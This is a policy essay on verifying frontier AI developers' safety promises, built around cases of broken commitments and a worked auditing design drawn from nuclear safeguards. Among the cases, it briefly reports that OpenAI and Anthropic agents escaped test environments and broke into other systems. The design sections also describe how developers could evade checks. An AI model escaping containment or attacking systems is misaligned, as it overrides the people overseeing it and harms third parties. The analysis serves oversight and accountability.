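Anthropic's dispute was about how much AI was speeding up its research. Its framework includes an early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. In August 2026 the company said publicly that AI was making its research much faster, but not yet by a factor of two. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the company was less certain in the private version, where it gave a best estimate of just under two and conceded that the true figure might be higher. METR calculated from private data that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

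METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models in July was low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. The public statement may have been correct, but it conveyed more confidence than the company had. Outsiders would not have known this without someone who could read both versions.

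In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz argues that a company should honour a threshold even when it thinks a particular crossing should not count, because companies in a hurry to release a model will always find reasons to make an exception. He accepts that companies must sometimes relax their rules, since otherwise they would never dare to adopt strict ones, but he wants a much higher bar for changes that affect a pending decision.

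Companies can also withdraw a promise openly. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its pledge to stop training more powerful models if it could not show in advance that its safety measures were adequate. According to *Time*, the company argued that stopping would not help if its rivals continued. Withdrawing the pledge did not breach it, but anyone who had relied on it lost its protection. A checker therefore needs to keep dated copies of each promise and record which version applied when the company acted.

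### Promises about conduct inside companies

Microsoft and OpenAI had agreed that a joint safety board would review major releases of OpenAI's most advanced models. In late 2022 Microsoft tested a GPT-4 version of its Bing search engine in India without that review. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, revealed this to *The New York Times* in June 2024. Microsoft at first denied it, then confirmed it after the article appeared. By then GPT-4 had been on general release for more than a year.

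It is less clear whether OpenAI broke a promise about computing power. In July 2023 the company promised a team working on the control of future AI 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, to be used over four years. *Fortune* reported in May 2024, citing about half a dozen people, that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests and never given it close to that share. Jan Leike, who had just resigned as the team's co-leader, wrote publicly that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. OpenAI dissolved the team that month. Because the promise allowed four years, a shortfall after ten months did not prove a breach, but dissolving the team made it much harder to believe that OpenAI would keep it.

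Public documents would not have revealed either case. OpenAI's internal records of chip use could have shown whether it kept the compute promise, but nobody outside the company had the right to see them.

### Agents that left their test environments

In the summer of 2026, the public learned that OpenAI's AI agents had attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Agents are AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, for instance by running programs. Anthropic also disclosed that its agents had escaped test environments and broken into other systems.

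Apollo Research points out that testing OpenAI's finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because the problem arose much earlier in development. METR later investigated how the agents had behaved and worked together. Cotra notes that both companies reported slowing some training to improve safety. After the episode, Altman promised to admit outside evaluators.

The companies admit that the agents escaped, but it is still unclear whether the companies broke a promise or a law. OpenAI's framework commits it to managing the risk of losing control of its models, not to guaranteeing that no agent will ever escape. An investigator would need to know what precautions the company had declared, whether staff followed them and how quickly they reported the failure.

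Two regulators are now looking into the companies. CBS News reported in October 2026 that one of them, the FTC, had confirmed sending subpoenas to both companies over possible violations of consumer protection law. The agency reportedly asked for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy, and later demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives. Anthropic said the inquiry could be costly and might force it to change its models.

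On 4 December, Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the European Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as early as that month. The Commission had reportedly already asked them how they contain and test their models. According to The Next Web, some lawyers argue that the AI Act's research exemption covers such tests. If they are right, Europe's strongest powers would not apply to the stage of development at which these incidents happened.

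### What exposed the shortfalls

| Case | Status | First exposed by |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's test of GPT-4 in India | Admitted after a denial | An insider |
| OpenAI's promise of computing power | Alleged | Insiders |
| xAI's late framework | Proven | People watching for the document |
| Google's late safety report | Delay proven, breach disputed | People watching for the document |
| OpenAI's missing GPT-4.1 report | Omission admitted, breach disputed | People watching for the document |
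| OpenAI's safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex | Alleged | A watchdog group reading OpenAI's documents |
| Meta's leaderboard entry | Admitted | Outside testing |
| OpenAI's o3 mathematics score | Difference admitted | Outside testing |
| Anthropic's early warning threshold | Judged plausible, not proven | An outside assessor |
| OpenAI's narrower access for assessors | Proven so far | The assessors' published terms |
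| OpenAI's escaped agents | Escape admitted, breach under inquiry | Classed here as company disclosure |
| Anthropic's escaped agents | Escape admitted, breach under inquiry | Company disclosure |

People reading public documents exposed four of the 12 cases, and outside testers and assessors exposed another four. Insiders exposed two, and the companies themselves exposed the other two. Journalists published both insiders' accounts and drew attention to several other cases. Regulators exposed none, but the main laws are new, and the European Commission had held its powers for only four months.

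As with the treaty violations, these are only the cases that became known and are not a random sample. OpenAI appears in seven of the 12, counting Microsoft's use of its model, but this does not show that it breaks more promises than its rivals. It has made many promises, publishes a lot about its models and attracts more attention than most. A company that promised little and published nothing would be unlikely to appear in the table.

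How quickly problems became public depended on what the developer had promised. Outsiders noticed missing documents within days or weeks, because they knew what to look for and when. Microsoft's unreviewed test took about 18 months to reach the news, and the dispute over computing power took about ten months. Developers also make their most important safety decisions inside the company, where so far only staff, assessors and the company itself have revealed anything.

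## A worked design for checking an AI developer

A regime built on treaty methods would routinely check developers' internal safety decisions. Suppose a developer promises that every model it puts into wide use, publicly or internally, has first passed a stated set of tests. The numbers in the design below are illustrative unless they come from a named source or current law.

### What the checks must find

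| Choice | Illustrative value |
|---|---|
| Wide use | Public release, or use by more than 100 employees |
| Declared deployments | 200 a year, counting each new or retrained model that enters wide use |
| Violation that matters | Five deployments in a year without the required tests |
| Deadline for finding a skipped test | 30 days after the deployment |
| Detection probability | 90% |
| False accusations | At most a 5% chance a year for an honest developer |

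The design uses five missing tests a year as a compromise, since one could be a clerical mistake, while five suggest that managers tolerate skipping them. But a single untested model could do serious harm if it is powerful enough, so auditors would check the ten most capable models before anyone uses them and sample the rest.

Nobody knows the right deadline. Brundage, in *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an "IAEA for AI"*, thinks a dangerous change to an AI system could conceivably take hours or even seconds, though the most dangerous activities might take months. A 30-day deadline would help only in the slower cases, which is another reason to check the most capable models in advance.

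### Sampling the declared deployments

To check a deployment, auditors would open its test file, compare the digital fingerprint of the tested model with that of the model in use, and repeat a few of the tests. The IAEA's sample-size formula shows how many of the 200 files they would need to open.

| Skipped tests | Chance of finding at least one | Files to check |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50% | 26 |
| 5 | 90% | 74 |
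| 1 | 90% | 180 |

If each check takes six working days, 74 checks would keep about two auditors busy all year. Checking the ten most capable models in advance would raise the total only to 81 checks, because 71 random checks among the other 190 would still give a 90% chance.

These figures hold only if auditors recognise every skipped test in the files they open, but a developer could backdate a file or test a slightly different model. If auditors recognise a violation only 70% of the time, 74 checks give about a 78% chance of detection, and they would need 106 checks to reach 90% again. Better tools may be cheaper than more checks. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* argues that automated checks can raise the recognition rate at almost no extra cost. Raising it from 70% to 90% would increase the chance of detection from 78% to 87% with the same 74 checks.

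A supervisor could measure the recognition rate by mixing altered files in with the real ones. If auditors spotted 14 of 20 altered files, the best estimate of the rate would be 70%, but the true rate could plausibly be from 46% to 88%. The regime's detection probability would then be between 60% and 86%. The supervisor should also include files known to be sound, because an auditor who flagged everything would get a perfect score on the altered files. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) recommends measuring the rate of false flags for this reason.

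That paper also separates catching a fault from reporting it. It assumes that the least independent outside auditors report only 60% of the faults they catch. If the 60% rate applied to each skipped test separately, the 78% chance would fall to 57%. If the auditor instead decided once whether to report anything, the chance would fall to 47%.

False alarms also add up over many checks. If each check of a file that is in order has a 1% chance of raising an alarm, an honest developer has a 52% chance of at least one alarm a year. That is tolerable if an alarm leads only to a question. If a second auditor examines each alarm and wrongly confirms 5% of the false ones, the chance of a false accusation during the year falls to about 4%, within the limit. If the second auditor also wrongly dismisses 5% of real violations, the detection probability falls only from 78% to 76%.

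### A draw that nobody can rig

A developer that chose its own sample could leave out the bad files, and if an auditor drew the sample in private, outsiders would have to trust the auditor. Karamuk, Glinka and Wolff (2026), in *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party*, propose a method that avoids both problems. They designed it for private collections such as secret AI test questions, but it would also work for a list of deployments.

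The developer computes a fingerprint of every item on its list and sends the signed list to several independent servers. A public network produces a new random number every three seconds, and a number that appears shortly after the list is registered determines which files the developer must open. Anyone can later confirm that the developer opened the right files. Any selected file it cannot produce counts as a failure.

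A developer might register several versions of its list and show auditors only the one with the luckiest draw. If each draw had a 90% chance of exposing a violation, five secret attempts would cut that chance to 59%. Karamuk and colleagues prevent this by allowing only one list under each agreed name and having auditors check with the servers what the developer registered. This works only if at least one of the servers is honest.

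Deployments appear throughout the year, so the draw could take place weekly and give each new deployment a 37% chance of selection. Auditors would then have three weeks to finish their checks within the 30-day deadline. Over a year they would still open about 74 files, but the developer could never assume that the checking had finished.

### Models left off the list

Drawing files fairly from a list cannot show auditors what the list omits, as Karamuk and colleagues acknowledge. If a developer left an untested model off the list, auditors would not find it even by opening all 200 files.

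Current laws do not solve this problem. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) finds that regulators cannot independently determine what internal systems exist, what they can do or how companies use them. California's SB 53 requires internal risk summaries, but these, like those under New York's RAISE Act, depend on the developer's own account.

Auditors could also work in the opposite direction, starting with the models that are running. At random moments they would pick a server in one of the developer's data centres, ask which listed model it is running and check that model's fingerprint against the one on the list.

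| Share of servers running unlisted models | Detection with 100 server checks a year | Detection with 230 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 63% | 90% |
| 0.1% | 10% | 21% |

If the unlisted models need only 0.1% of the servers, 230 checks have a 21% chance of finding them. A developer that wanted to cheat would use unlisted models rather than skip five tests on the list, which would carry a 78% chance of being caught. The completeness check therefore limits how well the regime can detect cheating, and opening more files would not help find unlisted models.

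Even 21% is optimistic, because it assumes that the server reports its contents accurately, which current chips cannot guarantee against a determined owner. A server can also switch models within minutes, so auditors could not give the two hours' notice that nuclear inspectors give at enrichment plants. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) says surprise visits to data centres are feasible today, but take a lot of labour and cannot provide continuous monitoring. Server checks would also miss any model running on rented chips or in a data centre that the developer had not declared.

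### Staff reports and company secrets

If a model is widely used inside the company, any of its users might notice that it is missing from the list. If staff had an independent 30% chance of reporting an unlisted model, the chance of detection would rise from 21% to 44%. Employees would need access to the list, or at least a way to search it for the models they use.

Informants would also need protection. Baker and colleagues propose making every employee's private meeting with inspectors the same length, so that a long meeting doesn't reveal who the informant is. They would pay rewards only for allegations that inspectors can confirm independently, to discourage false ones. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays informants 10–30% of the fines their tips help to secure. At those rates, California's maximum fine of $1 million would yield a reward of at most $300,000, less than a year's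 pay for many of the engineers likely to know of a violation.

The developer would have legitimate secrets to protect. The fingerprints on the list would reveal how many models it deployed but nothing about how they work. Auditors would read the test files on company equipment and publish only the numbers of deployments, checks, failures and redactions. They could delay publishing details of a security flaw until the developer had fixed it, but they could not delay reporting that a test was missing.

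*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) proposes that an AI system screen a company's code and experiment logs and report only findings relevant to compliance. This could help auditors search for unlisted models without reading everything. They would need to know that the screening took place every time and that nobody had tricked the AI system. The paper also recommends full-time human auditors at some companies, like the inspectors who have worked at American nuclear power plants since 1978.

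### From a question to a suspension

| What auditors find | Response | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|
| A missing file, a fingerprint that does not match or an unlisted model | The developer explains | 2 working days |
| No convincing explanation | Auditors interview staff and check every deployment by the same team in the past 90 days | 10 working days |
| A skipped test that a second auditor confirms | The developer withdraws the model until it passes, and auditors publish the finding | Immediate |
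| A second confirmed case within a year, or a refusal of access | The regulator suspends the team's releases and considers a fine | Until auditors confirm that the team has fixed the problem |

The first two steps would be automatic, so auditors would get deeper access without anyone having to accuse the developer. The IAEA similarly draws up a follow-up sampling plan when it finds a defect in its first sample. A developer that skipped five tests would therefore risk auditors finding all five once they found one.

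Baker and colleagues suggest partial penalties for the cases that will remain ambiguous, so that a developer cannot build up a large violation from many small, doubtful ones.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) proposes similar steps for research teams that cannot explain their own work. A failed audit would pause any release that depends on the work, and repeated failures would suspend the unit's authority to release anything. If the team did not attend the audit meeting in time, the work would go on hold until it did, so the team would gain nothing by delaying.

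### Would current penalties deter?

The answer depends on what the developer gains by skipping a test. It might save $200,000 in staff time and computing, or earn $50 million by reaching customers before a rival. The table applies the deterrence thresholds to the largest legal penalties a developer with $26 billion in annual revenue could face.

| Largest penalty | Assumed gain | Detection needed if a caught developer forfeits the gain | Detection needed if it keeps the gain |
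|---|---|---|---|
| California, $1 million | $200,000 | 17% | 20% |
| California, $1 million | $50 million | 98% | None is enough |
| European Union, $780 million | $200,000 | 0.03% | 0.03% |
| European Union, $780 million | $50 million | 6% | 6.4% |

In this design, the chance of detecting a single skipped test on the list is 26%, and the chance of detecting unlisted models without staff reports is 21%. California's maximum penalty would therefore deter a developer with $200,000 to gain, but only barely if the developer left models off the list and kept the money. The penalty would not deter a developer that gained $50 million and kept it, even if auditors caught every violation.

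The maximum European penalty would deter both developers if regulators always imposed it. If they imposed a tenth of it, deterring the $50 million gain would require a 64% chance of detection, far more than this design provides for a single skipped test. Europe's penalties may also not apply to some internal work, because of the disputed research exemption.

A larger fine would help, but it could also lead inspectors to check less often. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026) cites laboratory experiments in which inspectors inspected less when punishments were higher. The people they inspected still responded to heavier penalties, and did so more than game theory predicts. A law could prevent the drop in inspections by fixing the sampling rate as well as the fine.

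A penalty measured in time would work better when the developer cannot give back what it gained. Suppose skipping a test brings a release forward by three weeks, and a developer that is caught must delay its next release by 12 weeks. If each week is worth the same amount, the developer loses four times what it gained, so a 25% chance of detection is enough, whatever the company's size. For unlisted models, which have a 21% chance of detection, the delay would have to be at least 15 weeks. A delay would not undo any harm the untested model had already caused.

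### Nuclear tools mapped to AI

Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, looked for AI equivalents of 24 tools that the IAEA uses to evaluate states. The agency compares what states report with what its own inspectors collect and with other information, such as news reports. Krawec considered whether each tool could apply to model development or to computing power, how technically complex it would be, whether it would require international cooperation, who would be willing to use it and how soon it could start.

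Krawec discusses three of the tools in detail:

| IAEA tool | Possible AI version | Feasibility | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Database of public information | A shared collection of news, company announcements, research papers and chip shipments | High | Researchers could build it without anyone's permission |
| Voluntary reporting | Extra reports on incidents, outside audits and safety tests | Medium | Companies already publish some of this, but have to agree to publish more |
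| Itemised list of nuclear material | A confidential list of all the hardware in a data centre | Low | An official body would need the power to demand it |

These ratings measure how easily someone could set up each tool, not how likely it is to catch a violation. In the worked design, ranking the tools by usefulness would nearly reverse the order. A public database would probably contain nothing about a model used only by employees, while auditors would need the hardware list before they could pick servers at random. The database's high rating is still useful for deciding where to start. The IAEA's database refreshes twice a day, and its analysts spend five minutes to an hour a day keeping it in order.

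### Where the nuclear comparison fails

Nuclear accounting works because missing material creates a discrepancy between the records and the actual stock, but a skipped test creates none. The closest substitute for nuclear material is computing time. Baker and colleagues consider AI chips easier to account for than data or algorithms because chips have fewer other uses and take up more space. But accounting for chips shows only how much computing they could have done, and an unlisted model might need a very small share of that.

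AI models are also easy to copy. Copying leaves the original unchanged, so a seal on the original would not reveal the copy, whereas a container of plutonium weighs less after some is stolen. When a developer says it has withdrawn an untested model, auditors can confirm that the model is gone from the servers they check, but not that every copy is gone.

Developers keep finding ways to do the same work with less computing, whereas a bomb needs about as much plutonium as it did decades ago. Suppose unlisted models that once needed 1% of the servers come to need only 0.5%. The chance of catching them with 230 server checks would fall from 90% to 68%, and auditors would have to double their checks to get back to 90%. Baker and colleagues doubt that verification can indefinitely stop developers from reaching a fixed level of AI capability. They see its role as monitoring the most advanced models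 while others prepare defences.

Deadlines can become outdated too. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, a rival six months behind needs 12 months to catch up if it starts advancing secretly when a pause begins, but less than six if it starts two years later, because both countries have kept adding chips. A fixed inspection schedule would therefore become too slow. In the paper's example, the agreement stops being worthwhile after about 19 months, or 32 if monitoring costs half as much.

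Checks can also fail because their rules are vague. *Compliant But Unsatisfactory* (Jin, Asemota and colleagues, 2026) examines a standard for auditing the DNA analysis software that American courts rely on. The people who wrote the standard expected audits to restrict the software's use in situations where it had failed, but vague language and undefined terms let an audit comply without setting any restrictions. An AI developer could similarly pass every check in the worked design if its "stated tests" were too easy. It could also argue that a retrained model was only an update and did not belong on the list. But if every small update counted, the list might grow to 2,000 deployments, and finding five skipped tests would take 739 checks instead of 74.

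Finally, there are few leading AI developers. The IAEA estimates measurement errors from paired readings by operators and inspectors over many inspections, but AI auditors have no such history. If five developers each allowed a trial with 20 altered files and auditors spotted 70 of the 100, the plausible range for the recognition rate would narrow to 60–79%. But combining the results would be misleading if one developer's files were much harder to check than the others'. One advantage of having few developers is that auditors could work at all of them all year, which the IAEA could not do at its 1,300 facilities.

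### Logs and witnesses

In some ways an AI company should be easier to check than a nuclear plant. Its computers can record every test, approval and deployment automatically, and auditors can compare digital files exactly. Keeping these records also takes little money or computing time. Baker and colleagues estimate that storing the data that passes through a large model costs around 0.01% as much as running the model. Karamuk and colleagues prepared the fingerprints for a list of 100,000 items in a fifth of a second on a laptop.

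The developer controls those logs, so it could alter them or switch them off. Registering a fingerprint of each entry as events happen makes later changes visible, but it does not prevent entries that are false when written or reveal events that nobody recorded. Someone who was there may have to report these.

Baker and colleagues point out that data centre staff, suppliers and finance or legal staff may know about hidden computing, in addition to the hundreds of people who work on a large AI project. This strongly suggests that secrecy would be difficult, as long as people still do the work.

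People are doing less of the work of developing AI. Bodkin and colleagues report that AI writes at least 75% of new code at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. By August 2026, Claude was leading 26% of Anthropic's research and development work, meaning that it completed most of a task while a person supervised and approved the result. An employee can approve work without understanding it, so if AI agents also ran the tests, compiled the file and started the deployment, perhaps nobody would notice that a test was missing.

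Bodkin and colleagues would have auditors pick pieces of work and ask the responsible staff to explain them without help from AI. If staff could not explain a quarter of the company's projects, nine random audits would have about a 90% chance of finding at least one such project. If they could not explain one in 20, auditors would need 45 audits for the same chance. In the worked design, auditors could similarly ask whoever approved each deployment they checked which tests were run, what the results were and why the model was ready to use.
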